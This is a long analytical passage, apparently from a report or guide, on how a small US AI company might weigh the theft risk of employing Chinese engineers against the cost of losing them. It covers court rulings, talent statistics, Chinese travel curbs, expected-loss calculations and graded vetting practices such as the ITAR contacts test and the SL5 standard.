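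The deadline passed in early October. On December 8 the National Security Agency said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that target their models, research and people. Its statement, reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), did not mention vetting. The agencies may be helping with vetting quietly, since they rarely discuss such work.

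A small company can't count on this help, because the memorandum is about the country's most advanced systems, leaves the form of each partnership to the agencies and gives companies no legal rights.

### The Pentagon's argument about Chinese employees

In a March 2026 court declaration, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's employment of Chinese nationals made the company a greater risk. The dispute began over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in late February and early March by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense systems.

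In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, Anthropic responded to the case as a whole, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors" and that the Pentagon was using it to punish an American company for its public statements and its position in a contract negotiation.

The Pentagon's record also weakens the argument about staff. After 18 months of vetting, its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. The Pentagon can hardly have been surprised by Anthropic's foreign workforce, because employers have to petition the government for every H-1B engineer. Other American labs recruit heavily abroad too, so if Chinese employees make a supplier unsafe, the Pentagon has the same problem with most of the companies that could replace Anthropic.

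Two courts have since ruled on the designation under different laws, and they disagreed. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge wrote that the government was by then relying on only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust", and that it based its distrust on the company's criticism in the press. In September, a divided D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court's summary of its reasons covers the restrictions built into Claude, the tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation, but it does not mention foreign staff.

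The Pentagon made the argument, but neither court gave it as a main reason for its decision. No court has clearly rejected it, and another official could try it again. The law in the appeals case defines a supply-chain risk as the chance that "any person" might sabotage a product or extract data from it, which is broad enough to include an employee. It also requires the agency to give the supplier a chance to respond and to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A company could respond that its foreign engineers cannot reach the systems the government uses. The example company could not say this today, because all its engineers can change everything.

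The appeals ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

### Selling to the government

The effect of a government contract on foreign staff depends mainly on whether the work is classified. Classified work requires a facility clearance, which a company can get only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The company's senior manager and security officer must also hold personal clearances, so a start-up whose chief executive is not a US citizen would ordinarily need to put someone else in charge first. At the example company, none of the six Chinese engineers could join a classified project, including the two with green cards.

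Many unclassified contracts place no limits on foreign staff, some admit only "US persons", and a few admit only citizens. The two green card holders could work on contracts that require US persons, but not on those that require citizens. A founder should ask the customer to identify the restricting clause in writing, because a contracting officer's remark that the agency would "prefer Americans" is not a requirement.

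Small suppliers often sell to agencies through a larger contractor, but they still have to meet many of the agency's terms. June's presidential memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, and this also applies to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects those policies to become contract terms. The policies contain no rules on the nationality of a supplier's staff. A supplier would more likely have to promise that it can't disable or alter the government's AI system without permission, and show which of its employees could do so.

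Contractors are also unsure what else could disqualify them. CCIA, a trade association, criticizes the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the meaning of a supply-chain risk. That uncertainty is a reason to limit access to government projects, but a poor reason to stop hiring Chinese engineers for the rest of the company. If five people handle the government contract, the customer has no obvious reason to care who builds the company's product for insurers.

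### Building on another company's model

A start-up that builds its product on another company's model can lose access to that model because of a dispute it has no part in. Every business that relied on Fable 5 lost access on the evening of June 12, whether or not it employed foreign nationals. The June 26 exemption helped organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which probably included few small software companies. That same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to the risk analysis firm RANE.

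The next restriction might let American users keep access. If a supplier restored a model only for US persons, the example company would have to stop its four Chinese engineers without green cards, and any other foreign persons on its staff, from using it. If the model wrote much of the company's code, the four engineers would lose a tool that their colleagues used all day.

Government customers may also object to a start-up's suppliers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A start-up that uses those products could lose a defense customer even if it has no foreign employees.

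The obvious precaution is to keep a second model ready and test the product on it in advance. An open-weight model on the company's own servers is the safest backup, because the supplier can't switch it off. However, some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a defense customer may not accept them.

Listing which employees are US persons in case another letter arrives would mean collecting everyone's immigration status in advance, which would go against the Justice Department's advice on export checks. The company can instead decide now who would ask employees about their status, how they would word the question and where they would keep the answers.

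## Comparing the cost of losing engineers with the risk of keeping them

When no export rule or government contract settles the matter, the founders of a small AI company have to judge whether the risk of theft justifies losing an engineer, and to do that they need to know what the loss would cost. Researchers have good data on where leading AI scientists come from and whether they stay in the United States, but much less on ordinary engineers and almost none on small companies.

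### How much of the talent comes from China

The most quoted figures come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It uses the country where authors at the December 2022 NeurIPS conference took their first degrees as a rough guide to where they came from. Among authors working at US institutions, 75 percent had an American or Chinese first degree, up from 58 percent in 2019. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, splits the 2022 figure into 38 percent with Chinese first degrees and 37 percent with American ones. The Chinese share was 27 percent in 2019. Later accounts sometimes misapply the 38 percent to other years or to researchers worldwide.

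In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference. About 35 percent of the authors at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, and roughly the same share had one from an American university.

Conference authors are an unusual group because, according to The Economist, Chinese academics may have stronger reasons to present papers, while America's best researchers increasingly work at labs that publish little. The Economist also checked 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution. The share with ties to China is much higher on some teams. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that seven of the first eleven researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab were born in China.

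*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, looked at a more senior group of 217 people who ranked among the top 100 AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 by number of papers, citations or a combination of the two. Of these, 70 percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India. Some of that 70 percent may be Americans by birth who took a degree abroad. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had been at universities, so few would apply to a start-up.

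A founder can still use these shares to estimate how much longer a search would take. Suppose a company normally needs four months to find a suitable engineer, and suitable candidates turn up at a steady rate. If it refuses 15 percent of them, the search takes about 4.7 months, and if it refuses 38 percent, about 6.5 months. The second estimate overstates the delay from a rule against Chinese nationals, because many people with Chinese degrees have since become American citizens.

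### Who stays and who goes back

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. US institutions therefore lost a little over 2 percent of the group a year, during a period that included most of the China Initiative and a pandemic. CSET also found that 87 percent of its foreign-born or foreign-educated group was still in the United States in September 2022, though that group came from many countries.

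An employer who hires an established Chinese researcher therefore has little reason to expect them to return to China soon. But a small company may have trouble hiring one. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, and more than half of those 41 worked for seven of the largest technology firms. Only three of the 87 had founded start-ups in the United States.

Younger researchers are less likely to stay. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 percent had returned to China by 2025, compared with 12 percent in 2019. The share of authors with Chinese first degrees who had remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang's results are consistent with this if people who had settled in America by 2019 mostly stay while recent graduates go home or don't come. A start-up that hires people straight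 from graduate school depends on the group that is becoming less likely to come to America or stay there.

Chinese companies now recruit these graduates at conferences in the United States. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all had booths at the 2025 NeurIPS meeting in San Diego, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance said it was possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too. That would have been much less true ten years earlier. A founder who makes a Chinese graduate wait for a decision, or feel unwelcome, may lose them to a Chinese employer as well as an American one.

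### What suspicion does to the people who stay

Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned a year later to work at Google DeepMind. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He did not explain most of the other 60 percent because it involved internal information. He also wrote that he wanted experience beyond a single lab, so the statements alone may not have made him leave.

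Anthropic employed Chinese nationals, and Yao thought most of his colleagues would disagree with the announcement. He objected to the company's public language. A company that refused or demoted its Chinese engineers would give the rest a stronger reason to go. The United States kept Yao, but that was no help to Anthropic, which lost him to a competitor. (Another researcher with the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. A careless background check could easily mix up the two.)

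The largest survey on this subject, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), covers about 1,300 tenured and tenure-track professors of Chinese origin who work as scientists at US universities. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 61 percent had considered leaving the country and 45 percent avoided applying for federal grants. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* adds that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.

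Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on 2.3 million scientific papers to see who had moved. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began in 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. This is better evidence than the survey answers, because people who consider leaving often stay. SCCEI notes that most China-born scientists intend to remain.

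Engineers at companies may react differently from academics. They don't apply for federal grants, and the China Initiative's disclosure cases targeted academics. But an engineer can change jobs in a month, much faster than a professor with a laboratory and tenure. Nobody has surveyed Chinese engineers at small AI companies on how many would resign if their employer restricted them.

### China's limits on travel

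The Chinese government has also made it harder for AI staff to leave the country. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that several private companies were asking their top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek. According to The Next Web, the movement of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

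In July China's cabinet, the State Council, published wider rules on entering and leaving the country, which took effect on September 15. The main provision for engineers, summarized in the law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving if their violations of export or technology transfer rules may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who break the law abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

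Under the rules, officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and must give their reasons in writing, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). But journalists had reported informal controls before the rules existed, and those controls have kept spreading. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an account of that report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, adds that the requirement is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

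These measures mostly affect people who work in China, so they make it harder for a small American company to recruit from there. They could also affect its current staff. According to a Kyodo report carried in RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง*, the new rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign private companies. An engineer who flies to Wuhan to see their parents might be unable to come back, and officials could threaten them with an exit ban to pressure them. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders would not learn how China uses these powers until there were cases.

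The travel limits also make a decision not to employ someone harder to reverse. An engineer who returns to China after losing a job in California may be unable to accept if the company offers the job again a year later.

### What it costs to replace an engineer

Founders and investors have published very little about what it costs a small AI company to lose or turn down a foreign engineer. Most available figures cover all occupations or come from recruitment firms, which benefit if vacancies look expensive.

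SHRM's *Recruiting Benchmarking* (2026), based on data from more than 4,600 organizations, gives a median of 39 days to fill a job below executive level. National University's *67 Hiring Statistics* gives a national average of 63 to 68 days and puts the cost of hiring a software engineer at $8,000 to $20,000. The staffing firm KORE1 assumes a 90-day search for an AI specialist and estimates lost productivity at $500 a day, or $45,000 for the whole vacancy.

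That estimate covers technology jobs in general and is probably too low for an AI engineer. *How AI Changed What CTOs Ask Us To Hire*, by another recruiter, Newxel, estimates that a senior machine-learning engineer in San Francisco costs an employer $280,000 to $420,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and equipment. At the midpoint, 90 days of the engineer's work costs about $86,000 and should be worth at least that much to the company. Hiring and the vacancy together then cost $53,000 to $106,000.

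Visas can delay new hires. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, an AI start-up, and to hire some of its staff. Most of them joined Google within a day, but The Information reported that some had to wait at Windsurf for their visas to be transferred, which took several weeks in some cases and could take months in others. A small company that hires someone on a visa may face a similar wait and have fewer lawyers to shorten it.

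The largest costs are probably ones nobody has measured. A new engineer may need six months to learn a system that only a few people understand, and until then colleagues have to stop their own work to explain it. If the new engineer produced nothing useful in that time, the company would lose another $175,000 in pay and overheads. A late release could cost more than everything else combined. So $600,000 is a reasonable guess at the total cost of losing an engineer who is hard to replace, but less than a fifth of that comes from published figures.

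### When it pays to refuse a candidate

Suppose the founders have to choose between a Chinese engineer and the next-best candidate, who is American. Let *p₁* be the chance that the Chinese engineer would steal from the company while working there, and *p₂* the chance that the American would. *L* is what a theft would cost the company, and *K* is what it would cost to hire the American instead, through the longer search, the delay and any difference in ability.

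If the founders hire the Chinese engineer, their expected loss from theft is *p₁* × *L*. If they refuse, they pay *K* and still face an expected loss of *p₂* × *L* from the American. Refusing is cheaper only if

(*p₁* − *p₂*) × *L* > *K*.

If *K* is $600,000, *L* is $60 million and engineers stay for three years, the Chinese engineer's chance of stealing over that time would have to be more than one percentage point higher than the American's. Both dollar amounts are assumptions, not measurements.

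The prosecution data suggested an extra risk for each Chinese-born engineer of between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250 a year. The chance of taking files to an American rival is roughly the same for both candidates, so it cancels out. Over three years, the extra risk gives these results:

| Extra risk per year | Over three years | Expected theft loss avoided by refusing | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
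| 1 in 25,000 | 0.012% | $7,200 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.12% | $72,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 250 | 1.2% | $720,000 | $600,000 |

At the middle estimate, the founders would spend more than eight dollars to avoid one dollar of expected loss. Refusing to employ these engineers saves money only at the highest estimate, which assumes that prosecutors miss 99 of every 100 thieves or that AI engineers face far more temptation to steal than other technical workers.

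Changing *K* and *L* tenfold in each direction gives a wide range of answers. Each cell below shows how much higher the candidate's three-year risk must be before refusing them pays:

| Cost of replacement | Theft costs $6 million | Theft costs $60 million | Theft costs $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $600,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $6 million | 100% | 10% | 1% |

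The middle estimate of 0.12 percent is above the threshold in three of the nine cells, the lowest estimate in one, and the highest in six. So the formula doesn't show that exclusion is always a mistake, and a founder who is sure of the answer is probably overconfident about one of the inputs.

The row with a $60,000 replacement cost fits a company that has an equally good candidate available and loses only a few weeks. The $6 million row might fit a company that loses the one person who understands its training code just before it has to raise money. If a theft would also cost $6 million, refusing the candidate would recover its cost only if the candidate were certain to steal and the replacement certain not to.

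Few companies of thirty people could lose the $600 million in the right-hand column, because the owners can't lose more than the company is worth and most small companies are worth less than that. A loss of $6 million is more realistic for a company that adapts open-weight models and whose best ideas will be out of date within months.

This calculation covers only one candidate, but a hiring policy also affects other people who hear about it. If two of the example company's Chinese engineers resigned after it refused to hire another, the cost would rise to $1.8 million and the threshold to 3 percent. Legal costs would add to the total, because employment law forbids most such refusals.

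### Four policies at the example company

A company can also reduce what each person can steal. The founders of the example company could let all 20 engineers keep full access, exclude Chinese nationals, limit access by role, or limit access by nationality.

A rough comparison needs a few more assumptions. Every engineer, whatever their nationality, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of committing an ordinary theft, such as taking files to a rival. For the six Chinese nationals, the extra risk is added to this. Half of the $60 million loss comes from things a thief has to copy, such as weights and customer records, and half from methods that every engineer knows. An engineer who can't reach the weights or the records can cause only half the loss. If access is limited by role, four engineers keep full access, including one Chinese national.

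The table shows the expected loss from theft over three years at each level of extra risk, with the other costs of each policy in the last column:

| Policy | Extra risk of 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for all | $400,000 | $790,000 | $4.7 million | None |
| Exclusion of Chinese nationals | $360,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 | $3.6 million to replace six engineers |
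| Limits by role for all | $240,000 | $470,000 | $2.7 million | The controls |
| Limits by nationality | $330,000 | $520,000 | $2.5 million | The controls, plus $600,000 for each engineer who resigns |

Exclusion costs nearly $4 million in total at every level of risk. It is cheaper than full access only at the highest level, where limiting access by role is cheaper still unless the controls cost more than about $1.2 million over three years. At the middle level, limiting access by role saves about $320,000 compared with full access, so it is worthwhile if the controls cost less than that, including engineers' lost time.

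Limits by nationality do little better than limits by role, even assuming that a Chinese engineer is many times as likely to steal as other engineers. They restrict six people and leave the other 14 with full access, while limits by role restrict 16. At the highest level of risk, limits by nationality save about $270,000 more than limits by role. A single resignation would cost more than twice that, and an engineer who loses access because of their nationality has an obvious reason to resign. The policy also risks a discrimination claim, and the table doesn't include that cost.

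These results depend on how much of the company's value is in files that a thief would have to copy. If nearly all of it is in methods, limiting access to files does very little, and exclusion is the only one of the four policies that stops a Chinese engineer from learning those methods. At the middle estimate, exclusion would still cost $3.6 million to avoid about $430,000 in expected losses. The founders might do better to share a few especially valuable methods with fewer people.

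### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

If a thief gives a model to the Chinese military, much of the damage falls on people outside the company. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. The founders may care about national security, but the company has no financial reason to act on that concern, and a competitor that ignores national security will have lower costs.

If a theft did $540 million of damage to the country on top of the company's own $60 million, the combined loss would be $600 million, and the threshold would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, just below the middle estimate of the extra risk. Refusing the Chinese engineer would then appear worthwhile for the country. It would still cost the company $528,000 more than it saved, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

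This calculation is incomplete because turning an engineer away doesn't necessarily remove the risk. If they join another American AI company, the country is no safer unless that company has less to steal or better security. If they go to China, they can't steal from an American employer, but the United States loses their work and a Chinese company gains it. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the few researchers who returned to China tended to be influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose open models many American start-ups now use.

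The Hoover Institution found that over half of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers had never held a position outside China. Chinese labs evidently don't need large numbers of returning engineers to build strong models, so each returnee probably adds less than Yang's career suggests. Hoover also found that most of the authors who had trained in the United States returned to China. This is weak evidence about Chinese engineers in general, because those who stayed in the United States would rarely appear on DeepSeek's papers.

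The harm to people outside the company also varies widely. It is close to zero for a start-up that retrains an open model to process insurance claims, but could be very large for one whose model finds and exploits software flaws, the ability that may have led the Commerce Department to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June. The founder of a company with that kind of model has good reason to take more precautions than the company's own costs and benefits justify. Since the public gets most of the benefit, there is also a good argument for the government to pay for some of these precautions, for example by vetting people in the most sensitive jobs.

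### The case for exclusion in a few roles

Exclusion makes the most sense for the handful of people who can copy the most dangerous models. Limits on access can't protect a company from people whose work requires that access. A foreign intelligence service has the most to gain from recruiting them, and a stolen model can't be recalled. The Chinese government can pressure some of these engineers through their relatives, which it can't do with most Americans, and the new travel rules may give it another way to pressure them.

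The cost can also be low. At the example company, one of the four engineers who need to copy weights is Chinese. If a colleague could take over that part of the work, the company wouldn't have to replace the engineer. It would avoid $36,000 of expected loss over three years at the middle estimate, or $360,000 at the highest. If a stolen model would also do $540 million of damage to the country, the benefit at the middle estimate rises to nearly $700,000. That could easily exceed the cost of reorganizing a few people's work.

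This argument is considerably stronger than the one for a company-wide ban, but it has weaknesses. A state that can't recruit the Chinese engineer can try the other three. The engineer who loses the role may resign, which would cost the company more than the highest estimate of its own saving. The company could also require a second person to approve every copy of the weights, which would reduce the risk from all four engineers. And unless the government requires the restriction, taking the role away because of the engineer's national origin is probably illegal. The argument is therefore better made to Congress than to a founder, who has little power to act on it.

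### The case against exclusion

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote the retention study with Zhuang, accepts that nobody knows how many Chinese researchers spy. But he told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that it is very hard to imagine thefts large enough to match that contribution. Metz and Tan call fears about Chinese nationals stealing secrets "not unfounded", but their example is a hacker breaking into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, which a hiring rule would not have stopped.

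Sheehan's comparison is persuasive against a national ban, but it overstates how much research the country would lose. Other people would fill some of the jobs Chinese researchers left, so the country would not lose a full quarter of its research. The loss would be the difference between what those researchers and their replacements could do, and much of it might be at the very top, where replacements are scarcest. ITIF concludes from similar evidence that the United States should improve security instead of alienating the researchers it depends on. The computer scientist Kai Li told Physics World that losing talent to other countries is itself a national security problem.

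For a small company, the best argument against exclusion is that its cost is certain and its benefit is not. At the middle estimate, the chance that any of the six Chinese engineers commits the extra kind of theft within three years is about 0.7 percent. If the founders dismiss all six, they immediately lose 30 percent of their engineers. The real cost would probably exceed the $3.6 million in the table, because that figure treats each departure separately. When six people leave a team of twenty at once, some of them are the only ones who could have trained their replacements.

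## Vetting applicants and staff

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and finances, before or during employment. It works best against applicants who lie about their past, and can do little about honest people who change later. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. Infiltrators, who join with hostile intentions, may be harder to catch, so the known cases could understate their share. The paper also warns that many long-standing vetting practices have little evidence behind them. A small company therefore has good reason to keep its checks short for most jobs, and to repeat them for the few jobs where a dishonest employee could do the most harm.

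### Sort the roles first

Before vetting anyone, the founders should write down what each role lets a person copy, change or switch off without anyone else's help. The list should include more than engineers, because an office manager who controls everyone's accounts or a contractor who maintains the servers may have more power than most engineers.

Vetting should cover founders too, but a hiring check can't catch a relationship that a founder begins years after starting the company. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that companies should give other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. At a company of thirty, the person who intervenes would probably have to be a board member or an investor.

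Once the company has ranked its roles by possible harm, it can use graded vetting, with deeper checks for roles that could do more harm. Just Security proposes three grades for frontier labs. Most employees would need only a check of their export status and a search of government lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo vetting close to that for a government clearance.

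At the example company of 30 people, all 20 engineers can copy the weights, so all 20 would fall in the top grade. If the founders first limited that access to the four who need it, only those four would need the expensive vetting.

### The checks in order

Most checks should come after a conditional offer and before the new employee can open anything sensitive. California requires companies with five or more employees to make a conditional offer before checking criminal records. Checking after the offer also saves work, because the company checks only the people it wants to hire. If an outside firm runs the checks, the company needs the person's written consent.

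The company should first confirm the new hire's identity. Someone should meet them in person, check that their face matches both a photo ID the new hire chooses and the person who was interviewed, and hand over the laptop at the same meeting. Video calls are weaker evidence. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean workers who combined stolen identities with AI-generated images. The I-9 check comes too late to replace this step, since employers may complete it up to three business days after the person starts.

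Checking identity early also matters because later monitoring may not catch an impostor. Monitoring tools look for changes from an employee's normal behavior. Athow and Hale (2026) point out the gap in this method in *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*. An identity check can't help with someone like Linwei Ding, who used his real name and history.

The founder should next check education and past jobs by asking the university or employer directly, using contact details from its own website rather than the résumé. Applicants with Chinese degrees can order an online verification report from a service of China's education ministry. Many American employers confirm only dates and job titles, so a long technical conversation with a former colleague often reveals more. These steps catch invented degrees and jobs but not omissions, so it helps to ask every finalist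 for a complete list of where they have studied and worked, which makes gaps easier to notice and ask about.

The company should then search for the person's name on the government's lists of sanctioned and restricted parties, which takes a few minutes with the Commerce Department's free combined search. The search matters legally because American companies generally may not do business with people on the Treasury's main sanctions list. It is a weak way to find spies, because the lists mostly contain people and organizations the government has already identified. For example, the government sanctioned Ding's company in October 2026, more than seven years after Google hired him.

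List searches also produce many false matches for common names, so the founder should compare dates of birth and addresses before treating a match as real. Several Chinese universities with military ties are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Studying at one of these universities does not in itself put a graduate on the list.

The last check before the start date is to ask every engineer about outside jobs, stakes in competitors and government money. Many conflicts of interest are innocent, and people will declare them. An employee could declare a tie like Abdulrahman Alfozan's part-time partnership in a venture fund, and the employer could approve it with conditions. If someone lies, the company can dismiss them for the false answer without having to prove a theft.

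The company should repeat these questions every year, and the other checks when someone moves to a more sensitive role. Ding's first upload came three years after Google hired him. Gekker and colleagues recommend fresh checks whenever an employee's access changes significantly. Small companies easily miss these changes, because an engineer there often gains access to the weights when a colleague goes on holiday, without a promotion or paperwork.

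### The contacts test in the arms rules

The best-known official test of foreign ties is in section 126.18 of the ITAR, the American arms export rules. It applies to foreign companies that receive American military technology and employ people from other countries, such as a British manufacturer with a Chinese engineer. American start-ups could use the test as a model, though it does not bind them.

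The foreign company can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, substantive contacts include:

- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
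- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there

Under the rule, nationality alone does not bar anyone from access, but an employee with substantive contacts in China or certain other countries is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from DDTC, the State Department office that runs the arms rules, calls this test a "discretionary standard" and tells companies to try to resolve doubtful cases themselves. The test applies only to employees who need access to the military technology.

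The test is fairer than a nationality rule because it is based on what people do. It would cover an American citizen who draws a salary from a company in Shenzhen. But the item on contact with nationals is so broad that it is almost useless at an AI company. Read literally, it covers every employee of the example company, because they all work with six Chinese nationals. It also covers anyone who phones their parents in Wuhan. A small company can use the items on salaries, business interests and continuing payments, apply them to every country, and not ask about relatives.

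### The government's clearance guidelines

The US government decides who may hold a security clearance under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4, which took effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines, which RAND summarizes, include allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, sexual behavior and alcohol. No single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant. Officials weigh good and bad information about the person's life, an approach that DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the "whole-person concept". If they still have doubts, they decide against the applicant to protect national security.

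The *Foreign Influence* guideline lists conditions that can count against a person, such as having a large property interest abroad or living with someone, of any citizenship, who makes them easier to pressure. An applicant can fail to meet the guideline without having been disloyal. In February 2026, the administrative judge in *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026) found no disqualifying preference for another country but ruled that the applicant had not overcome the concerns about foreign influence.

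A private company can't copy most of a government clearance investigation. Gekker and colleagues note that clearance investigators may examine mental health treatment, drug use and foreign travel, take fingerprints, and sometimes use a polygraph. Federal law forbids most private employers from requiring polygraph tests and limits what they may ask about health. California restricts the use of credit reports in hiring, except for some jobs with access to trade secrets. The government also has intelligence files that start-ups can't see.

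The rule of rejecting anyone who raises doubts suits a small company badly. An agency that turns away a good candidate usually has others, and it is protecting secrets whose exposure could get people killed. A small company that followed the rule would lose many honest engineers for each thief it avoided. It would do better to copy the whole-person approach, in which five years of good work and strong references count in a person's favor.

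### The five levels in the SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, adapt government vetting for frontier labs. The name refers to Security Level 5, the highest in a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. The draft is meant to stop operations comparable to a thousand experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, which the company reviews at least once a year:

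| Level | What the draft specifies | Time between screenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary company access; a standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | 18 months |
| 2 | The same agreements as level 1 | Between 13 and 18 months |
| 3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Between 13 and 18 months |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel; a second person's approval for critical operations | Between 13 and 18 months |
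| 5 | Custody of model weights; the level 4 interviews; special handling rules and restrictions after leaving | 13 months |

The draft gives exact screening intervals only for the lowest and highest levels and leaves other details to a separate document. The highest level is due for screening only five months sooner than the lowest, so most of the extra protection must come from the interviews and duties, not from more frequent screening.

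Employees at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, which is more than 100 pages long. If the example company put four people at level 5 and the other 26 at level 1, it would have to screen about 21 people a year. That could easily become a part-time job, and the company couldn't act on much of the information it collected.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and ask whether labs need government help. A later version of the screening rule, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets labs choose between a government partnership and the five levels. The task force also lists equivalent screening of people who aren't US citizens among its *Open Questions*, which leaves a serious gap for a company with many foreign engineers.

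Screening all applicants equally is difficult because American court records cover only the years someone has lived in the United States. A company could hire investigators in China, but this can endanger people there. In March 2023 the police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five of its local staff. A short American record is not evidence against an applicant. The fairest solution is probably to check everyone's records where they are available and rely more on references for people who arrived recently.

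### What suits a company of thirty

The example company could manage with three access tiers, once it has limited who can copy the weights:

| Access tier | Who is in it | Checks before access | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff outside engineering with no special access | Identity, education, past jobs, government lists | Everything relevant if the role changes |
| Engineering | The 16 engineers who can't copy weights | Basic checks, plus questions about outside work | The questions, every year |
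| Sensitive | The four who can copy weights, the founders, and anyone who controls accounts or servers | Engineering checks, plus a criminal record check and long conversations with two former colleagues | The questions every year; the record check every 18 months |

A founder can do nearly all of this without security staff, in perhaps half a day for each person in the top tier, but the criminal record check is usually worth buying from an outside firm. The company would adopt the SL5 draft's limits on second jobs and its idea of levels. It should also ask people in the top tier to report strangers who show unusual interest in their work.

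None of these checks depends on citizenship. If the company takes on export-controlled work, it will also need to ask about export status, but only for people on that project.

### Commercial screening tools

Companies can pay for a search of an applicant's ties to foreign governments. According to CTech, technology companies use systems such as Strider, which monitors hundreds of Chinese "talent factories" that recruit foreign scientists. Strider says it builds its intelligence from publicly available data. The best reason to pay for the service is that this data can include papers and institutional web pages in languages a founder can't read.

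Strider markets a screening product to AI start-ups. According to its brochure, the product connects to a company's recruitment software, screens applicants "at scale", finds false résumés and hidden ties to state programs, and continuously assesses employees and contractors. The brochure gives no error rates and cites no independent test.

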